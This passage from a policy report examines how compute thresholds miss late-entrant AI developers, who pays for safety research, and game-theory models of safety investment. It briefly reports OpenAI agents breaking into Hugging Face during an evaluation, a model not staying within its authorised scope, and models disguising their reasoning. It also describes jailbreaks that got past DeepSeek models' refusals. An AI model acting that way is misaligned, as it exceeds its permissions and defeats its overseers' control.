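Whether followers escape these thresholds depends on how far they trail the leaders, which for open-weight models is probably six to eight months in general capability. Six months after a leader's run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a follower would need about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if k is 6, and 7.5 × 10^25 if k is 16. Of these two cases, American law would cover the follower only if k is 6. After eight months, the follower would fall just below the American threshold even at that value. It would still exceed the European threshold after eight months even if k is 60, because it would need about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

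### Where recent models fall

Few developers publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it with a formula that Ho and colleagues used in 2024:

C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

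Most large open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N counts only these active parameters. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so using the total as N would overstate its compute by a factor of about 18.

The formula can also be turned around to show how many tokens a developer would have to use before a model crossed each threshold.

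| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 FLOP | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion | Below both |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion | At the EU threshold |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion | Probably below both |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 420 trillion | Probably below both |
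| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion | Probably between the two |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, gives the parameter counts for the company's models. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which implies about 33 trillion tokens. About 3% more training compute would take the model over the European threshold.

The figure for Z.ai's model comes from *GLM-5* (2026). With as much data as V4-Pro, GLM-5 would have taken about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

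Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model, K2-Base, on another 15 trillion tokens, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). AgentWiki, an online reference site, lists K2-Base as having 32 billion active parameters. At that size, the extra training took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the original run would have needed about 37 trillion tokens for the two runs to total 10^25 FLOP.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes it as very near the frontier at release, second only to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives its active parameters as 104 billion. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as V4-Pro, training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Moonshot would have needed almost five times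 as much data to reach the American threshold. Kimi K3 therefore probably brought Moonshot no obligations under California's law, even though it was close to the best models in the world.

K3 is also a reason not to read the escape times too literally. Moonshot claimed that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot used the saving to build a model with more than three times as many active parameters and compete with the current leaders, rather than to match an old capability with less compute. A late entrant that keeps doing this may eventually cross 10^26, but by then it will have released several strong models that the law did not cover.

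The formula leaves out some compute that the law includes. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York and California count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the 10^26 total. Post-training could therefore push a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not. For K3 to cross it, post-training would have to use about four times as much compute as the pre-training estimate above.

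### Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold

Lawmakers could keep the compute threshold and lower it as training takes less compute. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told California's policy advisers that thresholds need a way to be updated, because distillation and better algorithms can let dangerous models fall below them. How fast the threshold should fall depends on catch-up efficiency (k), the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability shrinks each year. To keep covering the same capability, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 within a year if k is 6, and to 1.7 × 10^24 if k is 60.

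Compute is also becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a model's total should include failed training runs, or the compute another model used to write its training data. States with the same threshold might count compute differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whichever method kept them below it.

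A capability threshold would avoid the problem of cheaper training. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would trigger the same duties whether training it took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. But Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and that dangerous capabilities may appear during training, before the developer has tested for them. A developer would also have a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring new duties.

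Government testers could address part of this problem. AISI and CAISI already test open-weight models, and the European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold. But open weights can't be recalled if testers find a problem after release, so a capability threshold would need a cheap screening test that every developer above some low level of compute had to run before release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies by their spending. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. The FRONTIER Act uses spending only to sort developers already above its compute threshold, whereas this test would replace the threshold. A spending test would be easier to administer, because companies' budgets change more slowly than models do. It would also cover a rich developer's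 small models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many larger models at coding in 2024 and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

A spending threshold can miss late entrants much as a compute threshold does, because a company that can catch up cheaply may never spend $1 billion a year. The threshold would cover the hypothetical Newcomer, which spends $2 billion, but miss the Follower, which spends $300 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably accept this result, because they want to spare smaller companies and concentrate scarce regulators on the frontier.

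Duties could also depend on how far a model is behind the most capable one. In late 2025 the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. A rule that applied to every model within 0.2 units of the best would have covered all ten, however little compute they had used. But at that rate a leading model would fall outside the rule after about four months, despite being as dangerous as before. Regulators would also have to choose an official index, and the ranking of developers depends heavily on which capabilities the index measures.

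### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act tried to reach late entrants that catch up by distilling frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) reproduces the original definition, which counted a model as frontier if training it took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, or if a developer used more than $5 million of compute to distill it from another frontier model.

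Distillation can reduce training compute enough for a capable model to fall below an ordinary threshold. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the distilled model DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute.

The clause did not survive. The March 2026 amendment removed it together with the $100 million test, as Cooley reports.

Even in its original form, the clause would have covered few late entrants. The main duties applied to "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A newcomer that distilled a single model for $6 million would have had a frontier model but would not have been a large developer. The clause would mostly have applied to leading labs that distilled their own large models into smaller ones.

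A stricter version could drop the $100 million requirement, but regulators would then have to prove distillation, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer trained on another model's outputs. A test for distillation would also miss late entrants that caught up by reproducing published methods.

### Whether missing the followers is acceptable

The law's failure to cover late entrants may not matter much if society has prepared by the time they arrive. The leading developer reaches a dangerous capability first, the law requires it to test for that capability and report the results, and others then have some months to build defences. This works best against cyberattacks. Once users have installed patches for the Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found, a later model that finds the same flaws can do little with them.

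The argument is weaker where defences take years. A few months' warning is not enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against an engineered disease. Epoch AI raises the possibility that, soon after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. Even in cybersecurity, many organisations install security patches late or not at all.

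How much it matters that a threshold misses a follower also depends on which duties the follower escapes. If the leader has already published a good account of a danger, a second account from a follower may add little. But the leader's safeguards protect only the leader's model, so a follower with the same dangerous capability needs safeguards of its own, however many months later it arrives.

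## Who pays for safety research, and what do late entrants gain from it?

A late entrant that needs its own safeguards does not have to invent them, because early developers, universities, charities and governments have already done much of the research, and most of what they publish is free to read. It is hard to establish how much the early developers spent on their part, because none of them publishes accounts that separate safety from other spending.

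### What safety costs

The best-known official estimate of what AI rules cost is a poor guide to frontier models. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a €170,000 high-risk system, meaning one used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The estimate predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models. No reliable public figure exists for what those duties, or the American state laws, cost a frontier developer. Audits have no established price either, because Illinois's audit requirement does not start until 2028.

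Running an existing test can be cheap. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85, even with Claude Opus 4.5. But a full evaluation takes many attempts, and someone has to design the test first.

Grants give some idea of what designing a safety evaluation costs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers to work on frontier AI. In late 2025 the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That averages at least $450,000 each. One grantee was building tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Another was running a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

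Inventing a safety test costs a developer the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists such fixed, upfront costs among the reasons the industry does too little safety research. These costs are also a heavier burden for a small late entrant than for a leader, unless the late entrant can use a test that someone else has paid for.

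The known gifts to outside research are small. The AI Safety Fund has received just over $10 million since late 2023, some of it from philanthropists. To reach the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, a developer would have to spend a hundred times as much on AI over three years. OpenAI has also promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI created. According to Granted AI, a website that lists research grants, the fund is worth about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with a fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, but the figure comes from a third-party grants site. Anthropic and OpenAI give outside researchers free use of their models, usually worth about $1,000 per researcher.

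The companies' own safety teams almost certainly cost far more than these gifts. Outsiders can't know how much more, and even an insider would have to decide whether to count the computing power a team uses and the engineers who share its work.

The cost of holding back is even harder to estimate. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has not said what either decision cost. It may have used the chips for other work during the pause, and customers who wanted GPT-6.1 may have kept paying for GPT-6.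 Artificial Analysis was ranking GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so OpenAI did not go without a new model for long.

Time may be a better measure of the loss than money. If the pause delayed OpenAI's next model by the full two weeks, it used up 6 to 8 per cent of its six-to-eight-month lead over the best open-weight models. OpenAI probably lost more ground, possibly much more, to Anthropic and Google than to any late entrant, because the order of the leading developers changed so quickly that autumn.

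Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, they cost the company $75 million a year, several times the total money the AI Safety Fund has ever had. But customers pay for reliability and privacy, so much of this is ordinary business spending. Anthropic may lose more by forgoing the products these engineers would otherwise have built.

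Some of Anthropic's other losses are easier to attribute to caution. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June, within days of the release of Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, according to an AFP report in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. No late entrant has faced a similar order, probably because none had a model that worried the government as much.

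The leaders have also made it easier to avoid such losses in future. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Who publishes the research

Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made an early count of safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They searched the companies' websites and a large online archive of papers. They included a paper if one of the companies had published it on its site or employed its first author, and if it could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers from January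 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback and 19 were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Only nine were about testing for dangerous capabilities.

That survey left out every other company, so it could not show what late entrants contribute. A newer count covers nine companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, started it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, extended it to the end of May 2026. The count includes research relevant to extreme risks but leaves out model cards, which describe a model and the tests its developer ran on it.

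| Company | Safety papers, January 2023 to May 2026 | Of these, January to May 2026 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 8 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 7 | C |
| OpenAI | 28 | 5 | C |
| Meta | 9 | 3 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 4 | 1 | D- |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | D- |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | F |

Three companies wrote 114 of the 127 papers, or about 90 per cent. Better counting would probably not close so wide a gap, but the exact numbers mean little. Stein-Perlman says in *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024* that he mostly ignored collaborations and did not adjust for company size. He wanted researchers to score the papers for quality but gave up because he expected scorers to be hard to find, so a minor paper counts as much as one that changed how the whole industry trains its models.

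The grades in the last column come from the Institute's AI Safety Index. Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, including test results, safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and support for outside research. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert covered the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades. No company got better than a D+ for its preparations against the most extreme risks.

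The Index rewards disclosure because the experts can grade only what they can see, so a company with good safeguards that it did not disclose would get a worse grade than it deserved. Five of the nine companies answered the Institute's survey, and four of them took the top four places. Mistral, which did not answer and came last, told AFP that the Index was not suited to its approach to developing models. Moonshot, despite the strength of its Kimi K3, is missing from both the count and the Index.

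Totals also don't show how much of a company's effort goes into safety. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Safety's share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. But one reader pointed out that Finke had missed a separate Anthropic site where many of its safety posts appear. Another made the more basic objection that labs rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. If most of that work is secret, published research can't show what share of a lab's work goes into safety.

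### How the results reach late entrants

Late entrants can benefit from others' safety work in several ways, and the work is more open in some of them than in others.

| Channel | Can its owners exclude outsiders? | What it costs to use |
|---|---|---|
| Published training methods | Not after publication | Computing power, data and skilled staff |
| Open tools and test sets | Rarely, though authors can withhold dangerous questions | Little to run, more to act on the results |
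| Incident reports | Not if they are public; reports to governments can stay private | Staff time to look for the same fault |
| The Frontier Model Forum's private channel | Yes | Membership and a signed agreement |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may be the most valuable safety research that early developers have given late entrants so far. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version in 2017 as a method for making AI systems do what people want, and it is now a standard part of building a chatbot.

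RLHF requires many human judgements, which are expensive. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that replaces many of them with a written list of principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the list, and the developer trains it on the improved versions. A model also judges which of two answers fits the principles better, in place of a human rater. The method is especially useful to a company that cannot afford thousands of raters.

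DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 cites Anthropic's constitutional AI paper and describes using the approach, with the model's own votes as feedback, on questions where no simple check can tell a right answer from a wrong one. DeepSeek credited the approach with better results in subjective evaluations. So a late entrant did benefit from an early developer's safety research, but it reported an improvement in the product's performance rather than its safety.

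Test sets spread even more easily. The Frontier Model Forum says in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) that the AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capability Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory work with viruses. xAI did not pay into the fund, but it reported Grok 4's score on the test in the model's card in August 2025. This spillover is welcome because everyone is better off if xAI knows what its model can do.

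A test score protects people only if the developer acts on it. The Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that breached its danger thresholds. They also found no data on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI had paid almost nothing for the test, but deciding what to do about a bad result would have required staff and perhaps delayed a product.

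Safety frameworks are also free to copy. Anthropic published the first in 2023, with no earlier examples to start from, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed. The Forum has added a series of technical reports on how to write and apply them. Meta's latest framework covers loss of control, for which OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had already listed safeguards. This does not prove that Meta took the idea from OpenAI, and international pledges made in Seoul in 2024 also pushed companies to write frameworks. But Meta did have several examples to start from.

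Incident reports help other developers only if those developers can read them. OpenAI publishes regular accounts of how people have misused its models, and in August 2026 it published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Any developer can read these and check its own systems for the same weaknesses. Reports required by law go to an authority. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response Frontier AI Risks* describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to the authorities. A late entrant learns from such a report only if the authority passes the lesson on. California must begin publishing yearly summaries in 2027, but these will not name the companies or give much detail on individual incidents.

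The Frontier Model Forum's own channel for sharing information is a club good. Its member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and *FMF Information-Sharing* lists the three kinds of information it covers: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, including the methods of particular attackers; and signs that a model has become capable of something dangerous.

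Secrecy makes sense for this kind of information, because a jailbreak published to help every developer would also reach everyone who wants to use it. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that the Forum publishes safety practices and uses the private channel for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence. Users of models from developers outside the Forum bear the risk, because those developers may not hear of a weakness until somebody exploits it. In a later version of *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum says it wants to support work with the wider industry over time, but it does not say who could join or when.

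*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, reports a former OpenAI employee's remark that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which helps labs whose staff know each other. Researchers in San Francisco may hear about a result months before it is published, while those in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, probably won't.

### Why free research still costs money to use

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that companies do research partly to understand other people's research. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they defined the title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. A firm builds this ability mostly by doing related research itself. A paper on detecting deception in AI models is of little use to a company that has nobody who can repeat the experiment, notice where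 its own model differs and fix what goes wrong.

Their 1989 model puts this in a short equation. In slightly simplified notation,

z = M + γ(θS + T)

where z is all the knowledge a firm can use and M is its own research. S is the research of other firms, θ is the share of it that gets out, and T is knowledge from universities and governments. γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, the fraction of this outside knowledge that it can use. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M.

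Suppose that other firms have done 100 units of safety research and made half of it public, and that universities and governments have added another 50. The outside pool is then 100 units, and a late entrant can use a share γ of it. With no research of its own, the entrant has a γ of 0 and gets nothing from the pool. With 5 units of its own research and a γ of 0.3, it has 35 units of usable knowledge. If it doubles its research to 10 units and γ rises to 0.5, it has 60. In this invented example, five more units of research bring the firm 25 more units of knowledge. A large pool of free results can therefore be a reason to hire safety researchers as well as a reason to save money on them.

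Cohen and Levinthal studied American manufacturers, whose research mostly went into products they could sell. Safety knowledge may be different, because a company can be able to use it but see no profit in doing so. Their model also suggests that γ, the share of outside knowledge a company can absorb, depends on how hard the knowledge is to learn. Ready-made tools reduce that difficulty. Meta, for example, has published Llama Guard, a small model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. A company can install it without understanding in depth how Meta trained it. Methods for detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions are much harder to install.

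Money does not fully explain which late entrants have this capacity. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Z.ai told the Institute that it logs and analyses all internal use of its models and monitors them for suspicious outputs. It also said it avoids training models in ways that lead them to disguise their reasoning, a danger OpenAI had warned about publicly. Such claims are easy to make in a survey, and Z.ai had no papers in the count. But if its answers are accurate, it has people who follow the research and use some of it.

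### What late entrants have left unused

If late entrants made full use of published safety research, their safeguards should hold up about as well as the leaders' did a few months earlier. Government tests suggest that some do much worse. In September 2025 CAISI reported on DeepSeek's R1-0528, which it described as the company's most secure model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The technique was already well known, so DeepSeek could have trained its model to resist it.

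CAISI had an interest in this result, because it is part of the US Commerce Department and the US government wants American companies to win customers from DeepSeek. DeepSeek has also released several models since then. But Britain's AISI got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals just by repeating its requests.

The leaders' safeguards fail too. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although on some newer models this took its experts many hours instead of minutes. So nobody has published a complete solution, but late entrants have neglected partial ones that make attacks slower and more expensive.

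Late entrants have also neglected some safety measures that cost very little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had published no full safety framework when the Institute collected its evidence, even though they could have copied those of five other companies. The three Chinese companies are subject to binding national rules and may see little point in a voluntary document written for Western readers, but that explanation doesn't apply to Mistral.

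Judging by the government tests, DeepSeek took the parts of shared safety research that made its models more useful and left many of the others. This pattern fits the complaint about undercutting better than the complaint about using research without paying. If late entrants were taking too much from the shared research, their models would have good safeguards that others had paid for.

### What the early developers got from others

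Early developers also built on work that others did or paid for. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model, and OpenAI built GPT on it without paying Google anything. The people who developed RLHF drew on earlier academic work on learning from preferences. Philanthropists helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, and British taxpayers pay for AISI's tests, which the leading labs use to find faults in their own models. A full account of who owes what for public research would include what the leaders owe others as well as what others owe them.

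Late entrants also contribute to safety research by making their models easier to study. Interpretability researchers need to see a model's weights, and Anthropic reserves deeper access to its models for a very limited number of testing partners. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral let anyone download their models' weights. DeepSeek has also released copies saved at intermediate stages of training, which let outsiders study how a behaviour develops. The Institute's count of papers doesn't measure these contributions. They may or may not make up for the misuse that open weights allow, but a university group with a small budget may get more out of a free Chinese model than out of $1,000 of credit with an American one.

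Some of the leaders' safety research paid for itself. RLHF made chatbots less offensive, but it also made them much better at following instructions, which is a large part of why people buy them. Of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, 31 (39 per cent) were on human feedback. Some of these went beyond product development and dealt with supervising systems too capable for people to judge, but the 31 should not all be counted as a sacrifice for the public. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have much weaker incentives to study three other subjects: risks from many AI systems interacting, systems that are safe by design, and deliberately flawed models built to test safety methods. Three of the 80 papers were on these subjects. If society wants to compensate early developers for research that brings them no profit, it should look for work of this kind.

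Labs keep some of their safety work internal. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees of the three leading labs. Calvin French-Owen, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI did publish most of its work on extreme risks. Both may be right, because French-Owen had seen more work on everyday abuse. Google DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic. Two Anthropic researchers said that their company was generally willing to publish, even at some commercial cost, but did not publish everything.

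Companies often have harmless reasons for not publishing safety results. Writing a paper takes weeks, and publishing a successful attack on a model in use would help criminals. But the post's author suspects that companies also withhold some results to look safer than their rivals or to be ready first when the law gets stricter. The evidence for this comes mainly from the self-driving car industry. In a 2025 study, people working in that industry told interviewers that their companies guarded crash data because knowledge about safety gave them a competitive edge.

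Some work goes unpublished, so early developers spend more on safety research than a count of papers suggests, and others benefit less relative to that spending. A late entrant can't free-ride on a safeguard it doesn't know about. It has to develop its own version, paying for work that somebody has already done, or release its model without the safeguard.

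## What do economic models predict about who will invest in safety or slow down?

A developer may pay for safety research, wait for a rival to do it, or go without, depending partly on what it expects other developers to do. Game theory is the study of such choices. Its models leave out most of what happens inside a real company, but they help show when developers would share the safety burden and when they would race.

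### Five developers and one research programme

Suppose that five developers would each gain 40 from a safety research programme that costs 100, and that all five can use the results no matter who pays. No developer will pay 100 alone to gain 40, and two won't split the cost, because each would pay 50. Three will, because each pays about 33 and ends up about 7 ahead. The other two gain 40 each without paying.

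All three payers are pivotal, meaning that the programme collapses if any one drops out, because the other two would not carry on at 50 each. A payer that left would save 33 but lose 40. The arrangement is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own decision.

The free-riding does not reduce efficiency, because the research still gets done. The programme produces 200 in benefits for a cost of 100. Of the 100 left over, the two free-riders take 80 and the three payers share 20. If all five paid 20 each, the split would be fairer and each would end up 20 ahead, but the programme would not produce any more safety.

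It is also a stable outcome for nobody to pay, because no developer gains by paying the whole 100 if the other four refuse. Even developers that want the programme have a reason to delay, since each would rather be one of the two that get it free. Early developers may pay first, because they reach dangerous capabilities first and need the safeguards sooner.

Free-riding is a bigger threat to expensive research. If the programme cost 170, four payers would owe 42.50 each and refuse, so the research would go ahead only if all five paid 34 each. A single holdout could then stop research worth 200 to the group.

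Mancur Olson, who coined the term "privileged group", argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the largest member of a group tends to bear the cost for the rest. Suppose that one developer gains 120 from the original programme and the other four gain 20 each. The large developer will pay the whole 100 because it still ends up 20 ahead. The others can predict this, so they contribute nothing, and the large developer pays all of the cost for 60 per cent of the benefit. It will also invest less than would be best for the group. If a further programme cost 100 and was worth 90 to the large developer and 15 to each of the others, it would be worth 150 to the group, but the large developer would not pay for it alone.

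Customers pay for some safety work, which makes it less like a public good. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to its language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agencies lose money, so they will pay more for a safer model. The provider may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and captures only part of the value of its safety work. A legal minimum would raise investment, though a strict one might drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. A travel agency would have much less reason to pay to prevent a catastrophe that mostly harmed other people.

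### Subsidies and the safety tax

The five developers lose only money by paying for safety. A real developer may also lose performance. The safety tax is the extra cost of deploying a safe AI system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In slightly changed notation, each company gets

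performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^b

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^a ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the company does not cause a disaster. A and B are the company's productivity at each task, and a and b measure how strongly extra compute helps. When the safety tax, θ, is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. Each company's chance of winning the race is its share of the companies' total performance, and if there is a disaster, no company gets the prize.

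Suppose compute gets cheaper and a company doubles its spending on both tasks. This multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(a − θb). If a and b are both 0.5, the odds fall by 16 per cent when θ is 1.5 and rise by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5. Among identical companies, raising the price of compute therefore makes the race safer only when θ is greater than a/b.

Payments from late entrants to early developers could also increase risk, because they might act like a subsidy for compute. Jensen and colleagues found that, in their model, a very large subsidy to one company reduces the risk almost to zero, because the company gets far enough ahead to be careful, but a smaller subsidy can increase the risk. When the safety tax is substantial, it is usually better to subsidise the more productive company than its rival, but if the tax is very high, it is better to subsidise neither.

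Subsidising the more cautious company can also backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up and the cautious company may be unable to offset the added risk. If one company is more cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising the *less* cautious company is often safer, since this relieves the pressure on the company more tempted to cut corners.

Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically. In their model, companies all choose once, at the same time, and cannot use each other's safety research. The model is therefore more useful for judging how a subsidy affects a race than for deciding who should pay for shared research.

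### When the loser can also cause a disaster

A late entrant can lose the race and still cause an accident. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, where each state gives up some performance for every unit of safety. In the basic version only the winner can cause a disaster, but in another version the loser's safety also affects the risk.

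Let w be the weight of the winner's safety, with the remaining 1 − w going to the loser's. Let η, between 0 and 1, be how much a state minds its rival winning. In the simplest case, neither state knows how capable it is. Both then choose the same level of safety, which is proportional to

w + (1 − w)(1 − η)

If only the winner's safety matters, w is 1 and the whole expression equals 1. If both states' safety matters equally and η is 0.9, the expression falls to 0.55, so each state makes 45 per cent less effort than in the first case. Each state still gives up the same amount of performance for a unit of safety, but that unit protects it less. If the states hardly mind losing to each other, effort barely falls.

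In a plain-language summary of this work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that less capable competitors also have a reason to take more care, since their safety now matters even if they lose, but the overall risk still rises. They suggest directing incentives at the most capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. Late entrants could then contribute by sharing their research with those ahead of them, though most have published very little so far.

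A company that needs fewer resources to adopt a safeguard can use what it saves to develop AI faster. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance*, which introduces an online tool for exploring a related model, warns that technical safety research alone may not be enough to make AI safe.

What competitors know about each other's capabilities also affects safety. They may feel less pressure to rush if they learn that they are far apart, but they may drop precautions to win if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness about capabilities is safer unless a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. A small lead does not seem to do so in commercial AI at the moment, since the lead changes hands so often. Openness might be more dangerous if developers came to believe that one breakthrough would decide the race permanently.

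These results depend on the assumption that luck or nature has fixed how capable each competitor is. The model is also about states rather than companies, which have to consider customers and courts. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own.

### Letting a rival go first

Companies can also learn from each other's products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. A private test may miss a danger that real use would reveal. The companies use similar technology, so if one product turns out to be unsafe, the other probably is too.

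An invented example, in which neither company tests its product privately, shows why a company might wait. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that both products are safe and a 40 per cent chance that both are unsafe. A safe product earns 10 in each of two periods. An unsafe one costs its maker 20 and is then withdrawn. A company that releases immediately expects to make 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4. If its rival waits, the company also takes 1 of the rival's second-period sales when the products are safe, which raises its expected profit to 4.6.

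The rival releases its own product only if the first one proves safe, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. Each developer would prefer the other to go first. If both wait, they learn nothing about safety, and releasing in the second period would lose 2 on average, so neither releases.

Now suppose going first takes 4 of the rival's sales instead of 1. A company that waits then expects only 3.6, less than the 4 it would get by releasing at the same time as its rival, so both rush to release.

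Choi and colleagues found both patterns in their fuller model. A rush is more likely when releasing first brings a bigger advantage and when the companies' technologies are more alike. As the chance that the products are unsafe increases, the companies go from rushing to releasing early too little. Eventually neither company releases early, which is also what would maximise their joint profit. Sometimes a company rushes only because it expects the other to.

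An early developer that releases an AI model cautiously is therefore running an experiment that late entrants can learn from, though a count of safety papers would not include this contribution. But the economic model assumes that a company can stop the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it, which a developer cannot do with an open-weight AI model.

### How late entrants change the race by joining it

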